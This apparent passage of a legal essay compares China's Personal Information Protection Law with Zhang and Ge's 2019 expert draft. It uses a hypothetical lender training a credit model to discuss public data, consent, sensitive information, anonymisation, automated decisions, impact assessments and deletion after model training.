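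In that article, Zhang starts from the view that the law should encourage and support innovation. He wants developers of generative AI to be able to get the personal information they need, so at the training stage he would interpret the PIPL loosely or make exceptions to it. His reasons for particular articles of the 2019 model law are harder to establish, because Zhang and Ge published it with only a short foreword.

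Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It collects the public social media profiles of its past borrowers and adds its own records of how they used its app and whether they repaid. It trains a model on this data, then collects new applicants' profiles and uses the model to score those applicants.

### Using public information

Article 30 of the expert draft allowed a business to process information that people had published themselves, or that was otherwise lawfully public, within the reasonable scope of that publication. Articles 13 and 27 of the PIPL also allow processing within a reasonable scope, but they add that the person can refuse and that the handler needs consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights and interests. Liu (2022), in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构*, describes this as narrowing a person's right to decide into a right to opt out,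 and contrasts it with the European and American approaches.

The two texts differ more on notice. Article 32 of the draft excused a business from telling people that it had collected their information if the information was already public, or if telling them would be extremely expensive. The PIPL has neither exemption. The lender can message its past borrowers, but a chatbot developer that has copied millions of web pages usually can't contact everyone who appears in them. Article 17 of the PIPL lets a handler give notice by publishing its processing rules, though few of these people would know to look for the rules.

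Scholars disagree about what a reasonable scope is. Ning (2022), in *“个人信息已公开”作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用*, argues that the new use must objectively serve the purpose for which the information became public. If someone posts a CV on a recruitment site, a company may use it to suggest jobs but not to advertise training courses. A credit company may not use the courts' public list of people who have ignored judgments to offer them loans, because the offers do nothing to make them comply with the judgments. A company may profit from the use as long as it also serves the original purpose.

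The lender would fail this test because its past borrowers probably posted their profiles to keep up with friends, and a credit model doesn't help them do that. Some profiles may not count as public either. Ning, citing a guide to the PIPL by the civil lawyer Cheng Xiao, treats information as public only if unspecified third parties can get it. That would exclude posts in a family chat group and probably a profile that only friends can see.

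Zhang would interpret the purpose of publication loosely enough to let developers train generative models on public information. This is easier to defend for a model that learns general patterns of language than for one that judges borrowers. If training a credit model on holiday photos counted as serving the purpose for which people posted them, almost any use would. Even for generative AI, the reading is strained. *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制*, a 2024 article, concludes that generative AI can hardly satisfy the reasonable-scope requirement, whether the test is the original purpose or the context in which people shared the information. It therefore calls for new rules on public information.

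Zhang's reading also wouldn't remove the two limits in Article 27. Training on a past borrower's profile may have little effect on that borrower, but scoring an applicant's profile can decide whether the applicant gets a loan, so the lender would probably need the applicant's consent to score it.

It is less clear when a refusal binds the company. Ning compares two cases, both begun before the PIPL took effect, in which companies had reposted published court judgments containing the plaintiffs' personal information. Both courts accepted that the initial reposting was lawful. The Suzhou court held that the plaintiff could then demand deletion, partly because the judgment was harming their job prospects. The Beijing court held that the plaintiff could not, because allowing such demands would give the courts a monopoly over judicial data. Ning would have let the companies keep the judgments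 online with the plaintiffs' names removed.

A developer may also need the website's permission. Ning points out that publishing information doesn't give others a right to copy the database that holds it. Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, supports open use of public data for training but recommends an authorised interface where scraping would affect a platform's competitive interests. Wang would also require developers to disclose their training data once a product is on the market, so that people could find out that their information had been used and object.

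### Reusing information for a new purpose

Suppose the lender collected its app records to fix faults and now wants to use them for training. Article 34 of the expert draft let a business treat silence as consent to a new purpose only if it offered an easy way to refuse and the new purpose did not significantly increase the effect on people's rights and interests. Silence could not count as consent for sensitive information.

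This rule would have let the lender message its past borrowers and train on the records of everyone who didn't object. But if the lender relied on consent to collect the records, Article 14 of the PIPL requires it to ask again and get a clear yes. Many people ignore such messages, so the lender might end up with a small and unrepresentative sample. However, silence is poor evidence of agreement, because some people who don't reply won't have read the message.

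Zhang's later position partly resembles Article 34. He accepts that developers still need consent to train on information that isn't public, but he would interpret the limits on purpose loosely and adjust the rules on notice and consent. A court that followed him might accept that "improving our services" covered training a model. The court would find it much harder to read Article 14 as not requiring new consent when the purpose has clearly changed.

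Article 62 instructs the national cyberspace authority to coordinate special rules for AI, an instruction the legislature added to the bill's second draft after suggestions from departments and experts. But the authority couldn't use its own rules to create a new ground for processing personal information without consent. Under Article 13, only laws and administrative regulations can do that, and the State Council makes administrative regulations.

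The constitutional lawyer Zhang Xiang questions the emphasis on consent, arguing that the decline of notice and consent shows the limits of treating personal information as something each person controls. In Zhang Xiang's view, the law should instead protect people's freedom to develop their personalities without interference from others. This would direct more attention to misuse of information that companies already hold, while leaving room for the data industry to grow.

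For the lender, this approach would probably shift the focus from the signed consent form to the consequences of the score. That suits machine learning, because a borrower who agrees to "data analysis" can't foresee what a model will infer. But a developer can check for consent much more easily than it can tell whether its product interferes with someone's personality. Zhang Xinbao's approach keeps the more predictable test, but risks making consent so easy to obtain that it protects people very little.

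### Sensitive and anonymised information

The expert draft gave sensitive information "special protection" but did not generally require stronger consent. Article 28 of the PIPL lists examples of sensitive information, including biometrics, religious beliefs, health, financial accounts and a person's movements. At the third reading, the legislature added all information about children under 14 to the list. Article 30 requires a handler to tell people why it needs their sensitive information and how the processing will affect them.

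The lender's repayment records probably count as sensitive because they reveal so much about a person's finances. The public profiles will also contain sensitive information, such as a post about chemotherapy or a photo taken at a mosque. The PIPL is unclear about such posts because Article 13 waives consent for public information while Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information. Ning argues that the stricter rule applies because misuse of sensitive information is especially likely to harm people. On that view, the lender would have to filter these posts out or ask each person for separate consent.

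Anonymising the data would take it outside the PIPL, but text is hard to anonymise. Even if the lender removed every name, anyone could find a profile's author by searching online for a distinctive sentence from it, so the profiles would be de-identified at best.

*生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系*, an article on generative AI and personal information, proposes replacing an absolute standard of anonymisation with a relative one. A relative standard usually depends on whether a particular company could realistically identify someone, rather than whether anybody ever could. More training data would then fall outside the law. The danger is that a company with a larger database may easily identify people from data that is anonymous to another company.

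Zhang and Ge's model law partly addressed this danger. Under Article 29, businesses were to prefer de-identified or anonymised information where this didn't hinder necessary processing. Under Article 38, a business that gave anonymised information to another company had to check that company's security and sign a contract forbidding it to identify people. Before publishing anonymised information, a business had to assess whether others could reverse the anonymisation and what harm this might cause. The PIPL contains no such duties for anonymised information. If China relaxed its definition of anonymisation, rules like Article 38 would become much more useful.

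Sensitive information can come from users as well as training data. *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* warns that users may type private details into a language model and that the model may reveal them. *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection*, a 2026 opinion piece in Caixin Global, argues that frequent interaction between users and AI has made personal information harder to manage. It notes that the regulator's recent draft rules for large handlers include encryption, access controls, de-identification and anonymisation.

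### Automated decisions

Under Article 39 of the expert draft, a business that used automated analysis to decide on credit, insurance or employment had to explain the purpose, scope and content of the processing and obtain the person's consent. People who had not consented could demand human intervention or refuse to be bound by the decision. The article also prohibited businesses from collecting sensitive information for automated analysis without consent or legal authority.

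Article 24 of the PIPL does not require special consent for automated decisions, although a lender that uses them still needs a legal ground for processing an applicant's information. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Applicants have these rights even if they consented to the processing. Under the expert draft, an applicant who consented would apparently have lost the right to human intervention. The PIPL's approach is better for borrowers because someone who urgently needs a loan will sign almost any consent form.

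The PIPL also requires the results of automated decisions to be fair, and handlers may not use these decisions to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The NPC Standing Committee's records show that the legislature added the rule on prices in the third draft, after calls to stop companies from using data to overcharge regular customers. The lender can presumably charge riskier borrowers more. But if it charged a loyal customer more because the model predicted that she wouldn't compare offers, that would be close to the practice the legislature wanted to stop.

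The lender should therefore plan for explanations before it chooses a model. If the model produces only a number, staff will struggle to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. The lender also needs employees with the authority and information to overrule the model. The PIPL doesn't specify how much work a human reviewer has to do, but an officer who approved every score without looking at the file would add nothing to the automated decision. Zhang's 2024 argument for leniency concerned training, so it is little help to the lender at this stage.

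### Assessment before processing

Both texts require a company to assess the risks before it starts processing personal information. Article 27 of the expert draft applied to automated decisions, minors' information, and large amounts of sensitive information such as identity numbers. The company had to predict the risk of leaks, damage, distortion and abuse and propose ways to prevent them. After processing began, it had to follow up on the assessment and respond to any new risks.

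Article 55 of the PIPL requires a handler to carry out an impact assessment before processing any amount of sensitive personal information, using personal information to make automated decisions, hiring another company to process it, passing it to another handler, publishing it, or sending it abroad. The requirement also applies to any other processing with a major effect on people. Under Article 56, the assessment must consider whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing affects people's rights, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The handler must keep the report for at least three years, but the article doesn't require it to publish the report or send it to the regulator.

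The lender needs an assessment for at least two reasons: it uses sensitive information and it makes automated decisions. Hiring a cloud company to train the model would add a third. The most useful part of the assessment may be asking whether the profiles are necessary. If repayment records alone predict defaults almost as well as records and profiles together, the lender will find it hard to justify collecting the profiles. It should test this on a small, lawfully obtained sample before collecting thousands of them.

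The PIPL has no direct equivalent of the draft's follow-up duty, but Article 54 requires regular compliance audits. These audits matter for a credit model because its accuracy and fairness can change with the economy or the mix of applicants, which an audit of paperwork alone would miss.

### Deletion and compensation after training

A borrower may withdraw consent after the lender has trained its model. Under Article 47 of the PIPL, the lender must then delete the borrower's information. If deletion is technically difficult, the lender must stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. Deleting a row from a table is easy, but removing one person's influence from a trained model may require retraining it. The PIPL doesn't say whether a model can itself contain personal information. If it can, Article 47 might require the lender to stop using the model until the information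 is removed.

Zhang argues that technical barriers put individuals at a greater disadvantage, so the law must make sure they can exercise their rights. But he accepts that technical realities will limit those rights. In return for more freedom to train, developers would have to comply strictly with their security duties and reduce the risk to people as far as possible.

Zhang would rely mainly on regulators to enforce these duties. Ye (2025), in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护*, also wants a strong role for the state, but views the technology less favourably. Ye argues that existing rules neither protect users adequately nor prevent wider harm to society, and would use the state's coercive power to control how designers, developers and providers process data.

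Article 69 of the PIPL makes a handler liable for harm unless it proves that it was not at fault. Zhang's most controversial proposal would let developers of generative AI prove this by showing that they had complied with regulatory requirements. This would give them a reason to follow the rules and make their legal risk easier to predict. But regulators often take years to respond to new technology, and a developer could meet every existing requirement while ignoring a danger that its own engineers had found. If courts treated compliance as conclusive, the victim in such a case would receive nothing. Treating it only as evidence would let the victim argue that a careful developer would have done more.
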